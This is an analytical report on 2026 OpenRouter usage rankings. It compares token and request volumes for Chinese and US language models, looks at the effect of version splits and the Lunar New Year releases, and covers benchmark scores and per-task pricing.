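Wallstreetcn's *For three consecutive weeks, the usage of domestic models has surpassed that* (2026) explains that the list of nine models for 16–22 March combined Xiaomi's official MiMo-V2-Pro with a test version, very probably Hunter Alpha. Combining the two entries left the Chinese total unchanged but made room for another model, which probably explains the two US totals published for that week. With separate entries, the list would have included three US models, with 2.954 trillion tokens. Combining them added a fourth US model and raised the US total to 3.536 trillion.

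The largest case came in September, when Space Bunny Alpha reached third place within a week of its appearance, with nearly 14 trillion tokens (Chen, 2026, *Chinesische Modelle führen bei der weltweiten wöchentlichen KI-Nutzung*). Independent tests led to speculation that MiniMax had made it, but neither MiniMax nor OpenRouter confirmed this. The published totals of 62.22 trillion for Chinese models and 14.2 trillion for US models left it out.

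By those totals, the Chinese volume was 4.4 times the US volume. In late October, OpenRouter still listed the author of Space Bunny Alpha as "stealth", and the model ranked third over the previous thirty days with 46.9 trillion tokens. Counting it as Chinese would raise the ratio to about 5.4, and counting it as American would lower the ratio to about 2.2.

### Tokens compared with requests

Counting requests instead of tokens almost removes the Chinese lead. OpenRouter's Market Share chart for the week beginning 19 October gives each developer's share of text requests across all its models. The text version of the chart does not name the second-placed developer, but it is almost certainly Google.

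| Developer | Country | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | 26.5% |
| Google (name missing) | US | 20.1% |
| OpenAI | US | 18.5% |
| Z.ai | China | 10.7% |
| Anthropic | US | 5.5% |
| Qwen | China | 4.7% |
| Mistral AI | France | 2.0% |
| MiniMax | China | 2.0% |
| Tencent | China | 1.8% |
| All others | Various | 8.3% |

The five Chinese developers had 45.7% of requests and the three US developers had 44.1%. The smaller developers had 8.3%, more than enough to change which group led. On the token leaderboard from about the same days, the Chinese models in the top ten had 98.7 trillion tokens, more than four times the US models' 22.7 trillion.

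Part of the difference comes from counting only the top models. Google had about a fifth of all requests but no model in the top ten by tokens, so it contributed nothing to the US token total. Its usage was spread over several models, each with fewer tokens than the tenth-place model's 5.19 trillion.

Request length probably explains much of the rest, but long requests are not specific to Chinese models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 alone processed 8.23 trillion tokens, or about 1.5 trillion for each percentage point of Anthropic's share of requests. The two Z.ai models in the top ten processed about 1.8 trillion tokens for each percentage point of Z.ai's share. OpenAI's one model in the top ten processed about 0.5 trillion per point, which suggests that OpenAI's customers sent many more short requests, although counting OpenAI's other models would raise that figure.

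October's near tie in request shares doesn't show whether US developers received more requests in February, when the Market Share chart still counted tokens.

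## How Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models lost the top places

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost first place on OpenRouter to a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, in about the first week of February 2026, although Sonnet's token volume had hardly changed. Most of the US models that fell in the rankings between January and March were still growing or were being replaced by a newer version from the same developer. The main exceptions were xAI's Grok models. OpenAI's only model in the top ten on the archived lists from those months was gpt-oss-120b, which ranked tenth in late January.

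News reports tended to run together a model's rank, its developer's share and its volume. Rank depends on how a model's volume compares with other models' volumes, and share on how a developer's volume compares with the platform's total. If a developer's volume grows by a factor g while the platform's grows by a factor G, then

new share = old share × g / G

and the share falls whenever g is smaller than G. Codesota found that Google's models processed 4.0 times as many tokens in the four weeks to mid-April 2026 as in a four-week period a year earlier. The platform's total grew 11.1 times, so Google's share fell from 37.0% to 13.3%.

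### The top five from January to March

The table shows the five most-used models in four seven-day periods, with volumes in billions of tokens. The dates are approximate because the archived lists don't show which days they cover.

| Rank | Early or mid-January | 8–14 February (estimated) | 15–21 February | 20–26 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic), 552 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI), ≈1,380 | MiniMax M2.5, 2,830 | MiMo-V2-Pro (Xiaomi), 3,280 |
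| 2 | MiMo-V2-Flash, free (Xiaomi), 416 | MiniMax M2.5, ≈950 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI), 1,100 | Step 3.5 Flash, free (StepFun), 1,530 |
| 3 | Grok Code Fast 1 (xAI), 411 | Gemini 3 Flash (Google), ≈760 | GLM-5 (Z.ai), 950 | DeepSeek V3.2, 1,200 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic), 402 | DeepSeek V3.2, ≈740 | Gemini 3 Flash (Google), 838 | MiniMax M2.7, 1,080 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Flash (Google), 397 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic), ≈640 | DeepSeek V3.2, 742 | MiniMax M2.5, 1,050 |

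Four of the top five were US models in January, and none were by late March.

The February estimates come from OpenRouter's list for 15–21 February, which gives each model's percentage change from the previous seven days. The archived copy has lost the plus and minus signs, so each percentage could be a rise or a fall, but the neighbouring lists show which is right. For example, Sonnet 4.5 processed 549 billion tokens, a change of 14%, so its previous total was either 638 billion or 482 billion. Only the higher figure fits, because the model had processed 711 billion in the first week of February and its usage was still falling later in the month.

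The same method gives about 555 billion tokens for Grok 4.1 Fast and about 506 billion for Claude Opus 4.6 on 8–14 February. Adding Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash brings the total to 2.90 trillion. National Business Daily's US total for 9–15 February was 2.94 trillion.

Moving the period one day later affects first place because it replaces a day before MiniMax M2.5's midweek release with a day when the model processed about 400 billion tokens. This brings it roughly level with Kimi K2.5, and the newspaper ranked MiniMax M2.5 first for 9–15 February.

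By late March, token counts in the middle of OpenRouter's list were so close that rank meant little. In the list for 20–26 March, only 130 billion tokens separated MiniMax M2.7 in fourth place from Gemini 3 Flash in ninth. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were seventh and eighth, with just over a trillion tokens each. Lv's ranking for 16–22 March still had a US model in fifth place.

### Four Chinese models in the top five

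In the week of 16–22 February, four of the five most-used models were Chinese: MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Together they accounted for 85.7% of the top five's tokens.

OpenRouter's archived lists support this percentage. The same four models had 87.0% of the top five's tokens on 15–21 February and 83.2% on 18–24 February. The percentage for the calendar week, which falls between those periods, is between these two figures.

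The US model was Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. If the Chinese total of 5.16 trillion tokens for the week was 85.7% of the five models' volume, the US model had about 0.86 trillion. Gemini 3 Flash had 0.838 trillion on the earlier list and 0.912 trillion on the later one, and no other US model had more than 0.714 trillion on either. Liao, in *China AI System #4*, also names it as the only non-Chinese model in the top five for the later period.

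Gemini 3 Flash was almost certainly fourth in the calendar week, ahead of DeepSeek V3.2. Gülen reported that the top three models in data published on 24 February were all Chinese, so GLM-5 was still ahead of Gemini. In OpenRouter's list for 18–24 February, Gemini had passed both GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 to take second place. It was still second on 28 February, with about 997 billion tokens, according to CGTN's *Chinese AI models overtake U.S. rivals in global token usage*.

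The 85.7% figure describes a small group of models in an unusual week. MiniMax M2.5 alone had 44% of the top five's tokens on 15–21 February. KrASIA's *MiniMax, Moonshot lead AI usage*, published on 26 February, put the Chinese share of the month's top five at nearly two-thirds. M2.5 had processed 4.55 trillion tokens in February and Kimi K2.5 4.02 trillion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been OpenRouter's most-used model in the thirty days to late January, with 2.67 trillion.

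### Which US models lost tokens

The next table tracks token usage, in billions, for the US models from the four developers, with each model's rank in brackets. A dash means the model was not in the top ten or had not been released. The January figures come from OpenRouter's lists for early or mid-January and for late January.

| Model | Early or mid-January | Late January | 31 January–6 February | 15–21 February | 18–24 February | 20–26 March |
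|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 397 (5) | 545 (2) | 796 (2) | 838 (4) | 912 (2) | 950 (9) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 360 (6) | 385 (6) | 415 (5) | 437 (10) | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 259 (8) | 281 (9) | 321 (9) | – | – | 553 (10) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 552 (1) | 720 (1) | 711 (3) | 549 (8) | 509 (8) | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | – | – | – | 448 (10) | 1,010 (8) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 402 (4) | 340 (7) | 403 (7) | – | – | – |
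| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | – | 628 (7) | 629 (7) | 1,020 (7) |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 411 (3) | 526 (3) | 322 (8) | – | – | – |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 244 (9) | 303 (8) | 315 (10) | 644 (6) | 714 (6) | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | – | 253 (10) | – | – | – | – |
| *Tenth-placed model* | 170 | 253 | 315 | 437 | 448 | 553 |

Gemini 3 Flash fell from second place in early February to ninth in late March, even though its token usage grew by 19%. Over the same period, several Chinese models went from zero to more than a trillion tokens a week.

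Sonnet 4.5 lost first place before its token volume fell much. Its volume dropped by about 1% between late January and the first week of February. In that week, Kimi K2.5's volume quadrupled to 856 billion tokens, according to OpenRouter. Sonnet 4.5's volume then fell to 509 billion by 18–24 February, when its successor was already in the top ten.

A model could leave the top ten without losing tokens, because the volume needed for tenth place more than tripled between early January and late March. Opus 4.5's 403 billion tokens put it in seventh place in the first week of February, but the same volume would have left it outside the top ten two weeks later. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite dropped off the list in February and returned in March with 72% more tokens than before.

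Lv lists Gemini 2.5 Flash among the four US models in the top nine for 16–22 March, but may have meant Flash Lite. The gap between the two published US totals for that week implies that the fourth model had about 582 billion tokens. That is close to the 553 billion Flash Lite had a few days later, when Gemini 2.5 Flash was not in the top ten.

The Grok models did lose traffic. Usage of Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, fell by 39% between late January and the first week of February, before MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-5 came out. Grok 4.1 Fast more than doubled its volume in February, but by late March it had dropped below 553 billion tokens, a loss of at least 22%. A newer Grok model may have taken over some of this traffic, but none had enough to enter the top ten.

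### Old and new versions

OpenRouter ranks old and new versions of a model separately, so a developer's models can drop in the rankings after a release even as its total use increases. This happened to Anthropic in late February. On 18–24 February, Sonnet 4.5 was eighth and Sonnet 4.6 was tenth. Together they had 957 billion tokens, which would have placed them second, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash.

The combined volume of Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 rose by about 53% from the previous seven days. Sonnet 4.5's volume fell by 18%, from about 621 billion tokens, while Sonnet 4.6's rose by 7,597%, from only about 6 billion.

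Counting Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 together might also have changed the result for 16–22 February. They needed about 750 billion tokens between them to pass DeepSeek V3.2 and enter the top five. Sonnet 4.5 had roughly 535 billion, so Sonnet 4.6 needed about 215 billion. It averaged 64 billion a day from 18 to 24 February. Unless most of that use came on 23 and 24 February, after the week ended, the top five would have included two US models instead of one. But DeepSeek had older versions outside the top ten, and adding their tokens to V3.2's could have kept it in fifth place.

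The split of usage across Claude versions does not explain the loss of first place. The two Sonnet models and Opus 4.6 together totalled 1.59 trillion tokens from 18 to 24 February, well below MiniMax M2.5's 2.09 trillion.

Chinese developers' models lose places in the same way. MiniMax M2.7 and M2.5 were fourth and fifth on 20–26 March, but together they would have been second, with 2.13 trillion tokens. A new version can also exaggerate growth. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一，三位匿名模型“转正”后走向分化* later reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 grew by 43% in the week to 1 November, to 48.1 trillion tokens. Part of the increase came from users switching from the previous V4.1 Flash, and the two versions together grew by only 22%.

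Wallstreetcn's ranking combined the test and official versions of one Xiaomi model. That is easier to justify than combining Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, which developers can choose between. But whether versions are combined or listed separately can move a model by several places, so a ranking's publisher needs to state which method it used.

### Developer totals

Adding up each developer's models removes the effect of splitting usage among them. The table shows the total volume of each developer's models in the top ten, in billions of tokens, and the developer's share of all tokens on the platform. The January shares are OpenRouter's figures for about one day, and the April shares are Codesota's.

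| Developer | Top-ten models, early or mid-January | Top-ten models, 15–21 February | Top-ten models, 20–26 March | Share of all tokens, early January | Share of all tokens, four weeks to mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,016 | 1,275 | 1,503 | 23.1% | 13.3% |
| Anthropic | 954 | 1,177 | 2,030 | 13.7% | 12.3% |
| xAI | 655 | 644 | – | 13.7% | at least 1.0% |
| OpenAI | – | – | – | 8.9% | 9.8% |

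Anthropic's volume in the top ten more than doubled between January and late March, but its highest-ranked model fell from first place to seventh. Google's volume rose by almost half. The four developers' combined volume in the top ten grew from 2.63 trillion to 3.53 trillion tokens, but their share of the top ten's tokens fell from 74% to 28%.

Google and xAI accounted for almost all of the platform-wide share that these developers lost between January and April. Anthropic's share fell by only 1.4 percentage points, and OpenAI's rose slightly. Anthropic's large loss came between spring 2025, when Codesota put its share at 24.7%, and January. The January figures cover a single day, so the small changes for Anthropic and OpenAI could be chance, but Google's drop of nearly ten points is harder to explain that way.

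The size of xAI's loss is less certain. Codesota counted zero tokens for a developer in any week it was outside the top nine, so xAI's true share was probably higher than 1.0%. It is unlikely to have been much above 5%, because StepFun, the smallest of the nine leading developers over those four weeks, had 4.8%.

A ranking of individual models can reveal little about a developer's total usage. OpenAI's models processed 7.47 trillion tokens in the four weeks to mid-April, or almost 1.9 trillion a week, about 80% of Anthropic's volume. If none of them exceeded the 553 billion weekly tokens of the tenth-placed model in late March, OpenAI's traffic must have been spread over at least four models.

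OpenAI has since risen to sixth place in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* with its GPT-6 Luna, which processed 7.44 trillion tokens in the week to 7 December. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was fourth with 9.82 trillion, more than the entire top ten processed in the week of 15–21 February. Neither Google nor xAI had a model in the December top ten.

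## The Chinese models released around Lunar New Year 2026

Four Chinese open-weight models came out around Lunar New Year, which fell on 17 February. One of them, MiniMax M2.5, accounted for about 45% of OpenRouter's growth in the week when Chinese models first overtook US ones, although it was available for only about four days of that week. By the end of the month, token usage was already falling for three of the four models, including M2.5.

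### Why the releases came together

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 in late January. NVIDIA, which hosts the model, gives the release date as 26 January, and the software developer Willison covered it in *Kimi K2.5* on 27 January. M2.5 followed on about 12 February. According to a launch post copied on hunted.space, it was free for a week on Kilo Code, a coding tool, until 19 February. GLM-5, from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), came out at about the same time. StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash must have been available by about 21 February, because the company's paper from that month describes the model's first week on OpenRouter.

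One explanation for the timing is the anniversary of DeepSeek-R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. Epoch AI dates its release to 20 January 2025, nine days before that year's Lunar New Year. In the online discussion *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*, a commenter noted that the "Deepseek moment" was exactly a year earlier, but left open whether this was a coincidence. The comment is weak evidence of Moonshot AI's intentions. GLM-5 and M2.5 came out about three weeks after the anniversary but, like R1, shortly before Lunar New Year. Their developers may have learned from R1 that a launch at that time attracts attention, but MiniMax's announcement of M2.5 mentions neither DeepSeek nor the holiday.

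The evidence for competition among Chinese developers is stronger. Moonshot AI had released K2 in July and K2 Thinking in November. MiniMax released M2, M2.1 and M2.5 within three and a half months, and Z.ai had released three versions of GLM since the summer. If these three companies had kept to their usual pace and picked dates independently, all three would have released a model in a given three-week period about 3% of the time. The chance of a coincidence was higher than that, because these three weeks were singled out for their releases.

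The developers were watching one another. *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's paper, compares its model with Kimi K2.5, which was about two weeks older. *Step 3.5 Flash* (Huang, Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026), StepFun's paper, compares its model with models from five Chinese rivals. Tunguz, a venture capital investor who analysed OpenRouter's data, found that usage of open-weight models jumped when new models launched and that the leading developer kept changing. A company that waited until after the holiday to release its model could therefore have lost weeks of traffic to a rival.

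Stock-market listings are a weaker explanation for these releases. Z.ai and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January, which gave them new shareholders to impress. But Moonshot AI and StepFun were not listed, and MiniMax had been releasing models just as quickly before its listing.

### What the developers built

The table includes DeepSeek V3.2, which came out in December but was still among the most-used models in February. All five models use a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of a model's parameters (its weights) for each token. Context length is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once.

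| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Context length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26 or 27 January 2026 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | about 256,000 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | by about 21 February 2026 | 196 billion | 11 billion | about 256,000 |
| GLM-5 | about 12 February 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | about 200,000 |
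| MiniMax M2.5 | about 12 February 2026 | 230 billion (M2.1) | 10 billion (M2.1) | 204,800 |

MiniMax's announcement gives no parameter counts for M2.5, so the table uses those of its predecessor, M2.1, from StepFun's paper. The context length comes from Atoms, a software company's blog.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes two changes that made DeepSeek's model better suited to AI agents. DeepSeek generated a large set of artificial tasks to train the model to use tools, and reduced the computation needed to process long texts. A model normally compares each token with all the tokens before it, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek Sparse Attention selects the earlier tokens that matter and skips the rest.

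Z.ai adopted the same method for GLM-5 and found that it reduced this part of the computation by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on long texts. The company designed GLM-5 for programming projects that take many steps and adapted it to seven families of Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend. These companies competed but also borrowed a good deal, which was possible because DeepSeek published its work.

Kimi K2.5 accepts images and video as well as text. NVIDIA lists visual analysis, web development and coding assistance among its uses. In its Agent Swarm feature, a main agent splits a task among up to 100 sub-agents that work at the same time. According to Moonshot AI's Kimi site, this can finish tasks up to 4.5 times as fast.

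Moonshot AI's paper, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), explains that the training limited the longest chain of steps, not the total work. A swarm of agents can therefore finish sooner without using fewer tokens. At launch, the swarm feature was being tested on Moonshot AI's own site, so it probably added little to OpenRouter's traffic.

Kimi K2.5 has a modified MIT licence, which allows commercial use. The modification requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently. Most developers on OpenRouter would never reach either threshold.

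MiniMax presented M2.5 as a model for coding, web research and office work, including Word documents and Excel spreadsheets. The company trained it on more than 200,000 programming environments taken from real projects.

StepFun concentrated on speed. Most of its model's layers compare each token with only the latest 512 tokens, and the model drafts several tokens at a time. It produced about 170 tokens a second during its first week on OpenRouter. StepFun also kept it small enough to run on a high-end workstation with 128 gigabytes of memory. *Step 3.5 Flash* acknowledges that the model can repeat itself or mix languages in long conversations.

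### How they compared with US models

The developers' own tests put these models close to the best US ones. The table shows percentage scores on four tests:

- SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real bugs in open-source software.
- Terminal-Bench 2.0 sets tasks that a model carries out through a computer's command line.
- BrowseComp asks questions that require long searches of the web. These scores are for agents that clear out old material when their context fills up.
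- SWE-rebench resembles SWE-bench but uses recent bugs, which models are less likely to have seen in training.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | BrowseComp | SWE-rebench, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2 | – | 76.3 | – |
| GLM-5 | 77.8 | 56.2 | 75.9 | 42.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8 | 50.8 | 74.9 | 37.9 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 74.4 | 51.0 | 69.0 | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73.1 | 46.4 | 67.6 | – |
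| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | – | 52.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9 | 59.3 | 57.8 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 65.8 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2 | 54.2 | 59.2 | 46.7 |

The Chinese models' clearest advantage was in web research, where all five beat the three US models that had scores. On SWE-bench Verified, M2.5 was within a point of Claude Opus 4.5. MiniMax also tested M2.5 against the newer Opus 4.6 with two different coding agents, the programs that let a model read and edit files. M2.5 led by 79.7 to 78.9 with one agent and by 76.1 to 75.9 with the other. Changing the agent affected the scores much more than changing the model, so leads this small mean little. MiniMax's M2.5 page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, links to a leaderboard where the model scores only 75.8 on SWE-bench Verified.

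The gap was wider on SWE-rebench, which tests models on recent bugs. GLM-5 trailed GPT-5.2 by 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified but by 9.6 on SWE-rebench. Kimi K2.5 was slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro on SWE-bench Verified but nearly nine points behind on SWE-rebench. GLM-5 did almost as well as Opus 4.5 on SWE-rebench but trailed Opus 4.6 by almost 11 points.

GLM-5 was also weaker than Opus 4.5 on long projects in Z.ai's internal tests. When each programming task built on the previous ones, GLM-5 completed 52.3% of the tasks and Opus 4.5 completed 61.6%. *GLM-5* attributes this gap to errors that accumulate from one task to the next. This result deserves more weight than the narrow wins because Z.ai had no reason to exaggerate its own model's shortcomings.

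Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 144.6 on the index, about the same as o4-mini, which OpenAI had released nearly eight months earlier. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0.

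The Chinese models that overtook US models in token volume were good enough for a great deal of work, but they were not the most capable available. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still have the strongest public models, and the best Chinese models are some months behind.

### What the launches added

OpenRouter's total volume grew by 3.21 trillion tokens, or roughly a third, in the week of 9–15 February. M2.5 accounted for 1.44 trillion of that increase. OpenRouter's lists support this figure, since they imply that M2.5 processed about 950 billion tokens up to 14 February and roughly 400 billion more the next day.

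Some of this usage came from people switching from the older M2.1 rather than from new demand. M2.1 was either fourth or sixth on the list for 31 January to 6 February, so it had between 403 and 711 billion tokens that week. If all its users had switched to M2.5 on 12 February and used it at the same rate, they would have accounted for at most about 400 billion tokens by the end of the week. The remaining tokens, more than a trillion, must have come from users of other models or from additional use.

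The Chinese lead in February depended on M2.5. Without it, the Chinese total for 9–15 February would have been 2.68 trillion tokens, below the US total of 2.94 trillion, though users who would otherwise have stayed on M2.1 might have closed that gap. They probably could not have done so the following week, when M2.5 supplied about 2.8 trillion of the 5.16 trillion Chinese tokens. Without those, Chinese models would have had about 2.3 trillion tokens, about 0.4 trillion fewer than US models, unless M2.1 had kept nearly all its traffic.

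A fairly small amount of programming work can produce token volumes this large. MiniMax reported that M2.5 used an average of 3.52 million tokens per SWE-bench Verified task. At that rate, its 1.44 trillion tokens would cover about 410,000 bug fixes.

Some Chinese models also wrote longer answers. In Moonshot AI's comparison on seven tests of mathematics, science and programming, Kimi K2.5 wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens as Gemini 3 Pro. Longer answers could have raised Kimi K2.5's token volume on OpenRouter only slightly, because prompts made up more than 90% of the platform's tokens in late 2025.

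### Trial use and lasting use

A new model attracts developers who want to try it once, as well as those who go on to build products with it. OpenRouter's figures don't separate the two groups, but trial use should fade within a few weeks. The table shows each model's volume, in billions of tokens, until late March, the sixth week after M2.5 and GLM-5 came out. Ranges and limits are inferred from the volumes of models ranked just above or below.

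| Model | 31 January–6 February | 8–14 February | 15–21 February | 18–24 February | Last week of February (CGTN) | 20–26 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | – | ≈950 | 2,830 | 2,090 | ≈1,700 | 1,050 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 856 | ≈1,380 | 1,100 | 714–912 | under 997 | under 1,050 |
| GLM-5 | – | – | 950 | 714–912 | over 600 | under 1,050 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 403–711 | ≈740 | 742 | 714–912 | under 997 | 1,200 |
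| Step 3.5 Flash (free) | under 315 | – | under 437 | under 448 | – | 1,530 |

M2.5's use fell soon after its peak. It processed 740 billion fewer tokens on 22–24 February than on 15–17 February, a drop of about half judging by KrASIA's total for the month. The free week on Kilo Code ended between those periods, which probably contributed, although OpenRouter's totals don't show how much traffic came from the offer. Use of Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 fell at the same time, so fading curiosity or competition must also have contributed.

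By its sixth week, M2.5's volume had fallen to 37% of its peak. Its successor, M2.7, was processing slightly more, which brought their combined volume to 75% of that peak. Lasting demand for M2.5 was therefore between 37% and 75% of the peak, depending on how many M2.7 users had switched from M2.5. Even 37% is substantial for a model that a newer version had begun to replace. But M2.5's share of all tokens on the platform fell from about 20% to about 5%, partly because the platform was growing.

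Kimi K2.5 kept growing for more than two weeks, longer than curiosity about a new model would normally last. It then lost at least a third of its volume within ten days, just after M2.5 and GLM-5 came out. Some of its users probably switched to them, which would mean the launches partly moved tokens from one Chinese model to another. GLM-5 peaked lower and soon dropped out of the newspaper's nine models, so its lasting use is hard to estimate.

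The evidence of lasting use is strongest for DeepSeek V3.2. Its token volume hardly changed in February, while usage of newer models rose and fell, and by late March it had grown by 62%. The model was almost four months old by then, so curiosity about a new release doesn't explain the increase.

Step 3.5 Flash moved in the opposite direction to M2.5, rising from outside the top ten throughout February to second by late March. Its volume by then was more than three times the most it could have had in February without making the top ten. Developers evidently kept using it well after its launch, but the figures are for the free variant, so they don't show how many would have paid for it.

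Tunguz concluded that each cluster of releases raised the volume of open-weight models to a new plateau. The February figures for Chinese models as a group fit this. Even after falling 40% at the end of the month, their total was 37% higher than in the week before M2.5 came out. But Tunguz found that two individual developers, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, later lost share to Xiaomi, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek.

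### Alibaba and ByteDance

Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, also released models just before the holiday. Alibaba released Qwen3.5, and ByteDance released Doubao Seed 2.0. Neither model appeared in OpenRouter's top ten for 15–21 or 18–24 February, so each processed fewer than 450 billion tokens there in both periods.

ByteDance kept its model's weights private, so other companies could not host the model. It served the model mainly through its own app and cloud service in China, and few of its customers had any reason to go through a US router.

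Alibaba published Qwen's weights, so lack of access cannot explain why Qwen did not rank. Developers probably spread their use over many versions of Qwen, none of which had enough tokens to rank. Qwen had appeared on OpenRouter's Market Share chart in November, when no Chinese model was among the top nine. Qwen3.6 Plus ranked in early April, mostly through its free variant.

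## Prices, free access and the difference between tokens and money

At February 2026 list prices, the same programming job cost nearly 18 times as much on Claude Opus 4.6 as on MiniMax M2.5. Chinese models could therefore process most of the tokens on OpenRouter while US developers received most of the money. In mid-April, open-weight models accounted for 48% of paid tokens but only 15% of spending.

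### List prices in February

Developers quote API prices per million tokens of input (the prompt) and output (the completion). In late February, Gülen listed MiniMax M2.5 at $0.30 for input and $1.10 for output, GLM-5 at $0.30 and $2.55, and Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 and $25.

TokenCalc's *Minimax/Minimax M2.5* confirms the OpenRouter rates for M2.5. MiniMax charged only 10 cents more per million output tokens on its own API. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* confirms the Opus rates and adds that Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $37.50 per million output tokens when a prompt exceeded 200,000 tokens. M2.5 can accept prompts only up to about that length.

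The $0.30 input price given for GLM-5 is probably wrong, and may be M2.5's price repeated by mistake. *GLM-5*, an article on Hugging Face, lists Z.ai's official rates as $1.00 for input and $3.20 for output. StormRouter's *Z.ai*, a price list from early April, pairs the $2.55 output price with an input price of $0.95.

Take a job with 10 million input tokens and 0.5 million output tokens, close to the average mix on OpenRouter in late 2025. Without caching, which the next part explains, it costs:

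- on M2.5, 10 × $0.30 + 0.5 × $1.10 = $3.55
- on Opus 4.6, 10 × $5 + 0.5 × $25 = $62.50

The table adds GLM-5 at its official price and DeepSeek V3.2 at the official price given in *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026). The cached prices for M2.5 and GLM-5 come from OpenRouter's *MiniMax* and *Z.ai* pages and date from late 2026.

| Model | Input, per million | Cached input, per million | Output, per million | Cost of the job | Opus 4.6 cost as a multiple |
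|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.28 | $0.028 | $0.42 | $3.01 | 20.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | $0.30 | $0.06 | $1.10 | $3.55 | 17.6 |
| GLM-5 | $1.00 | $0.20 | $3.20 | $11.60 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 | $62.50 | 1 |

Gülen described Opus 4.6 as roughly 10 to 20 times as expensive as its Chinese rivals. That is right for M2.5 but about double the true ratio for GLM-5.

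### The cost of finished work

An agent sends much of the same text with every request. With caching, a host can store its work on the opening part of a prompt and charge a lower rate when the next request begins the same way. If 80% of the input came from the cache, the cost of the job would fall to $1.63 on M2.5 and $26.50 on Opus 4.6, before Anthropic's extra charge for storing the cache.

The ratio barely changes in that case, but hosts differ in how well they cache. In December, the share of GLM-5's input that came from the cache ranged from 39% at one host to 89% at another, according to OpenRouter. A developer who moved from a Claude service that caches well to a host without caching would save much less than the difference in list prices.

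Failed attempts also raise the cost of a completed task, which PitchBook (2026) defines as the cost of one attempt multiplied by the expected number of attempts. A model that succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts needs 1/p attempts on average. On SWE-rebench, GLM-5 fixed 42.1% of recent software bugs and Opus 4.6 fixed 52.9%. At those rates, a completed job would cost $27.55 on GLM-5 and $118.15 on Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 would then cost 4.3 times as much as GLM-5, compared with 5.4 times for a single attempt.

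PitchBook points out that this formula makes cheap models look better than they are, because a model that misreads a task once will tend to misread it again. The formula also leaves out the time it takes someone to notice the failure.

Longer answers matter less, since output is a small part of the bill. But an agent's output usually becomes part of its next prompt, so a wordy model can increase both input and output tokens. The table shows how these factors change the comparison between M2.5 and Opus 4.6.

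| Case | M2.5 | Opus 4.6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caching, one attempt | $3.55 | $62.50 | 17.6 |
| 80% of input cached on both | $1.63 | $26.50 | 16.3 |
| 80% of input cached on Opus 4.6 only | $3.55 | $26.50 | 7.5 |
| M2.5 writes twice as much output | $4.10 | $62.50 | 15.2 |
| M2.5 uses twice as much input and output | $7.10 | $62.50 | 8.8 |
| M2.5 needs three attempts | $10.65 | $62.50 | 5.9 |
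| M2.5 needs three attempts, and only Opus 4.6 has caching | $10.65 | $26.50 | 2.5 |

M2.5 stays cheaper in every row. One measurement of whole tasks also found a smaller gap than list prices imply. PixelMind AI's *Chinese Models Now Run 60% of OpenRouter Traffic* reports that CNBC ran one standard set of tests on several models. A complete run cost about $4,811 on Claude, $1,071 on DeepSeek and $948 on Kimi, so Claude cost about 4.5 to 5 times as much as the other two. The report is second-hand and doesn't name the model versions, so it can't serve as a check on M2.5.

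### Why the prices differed

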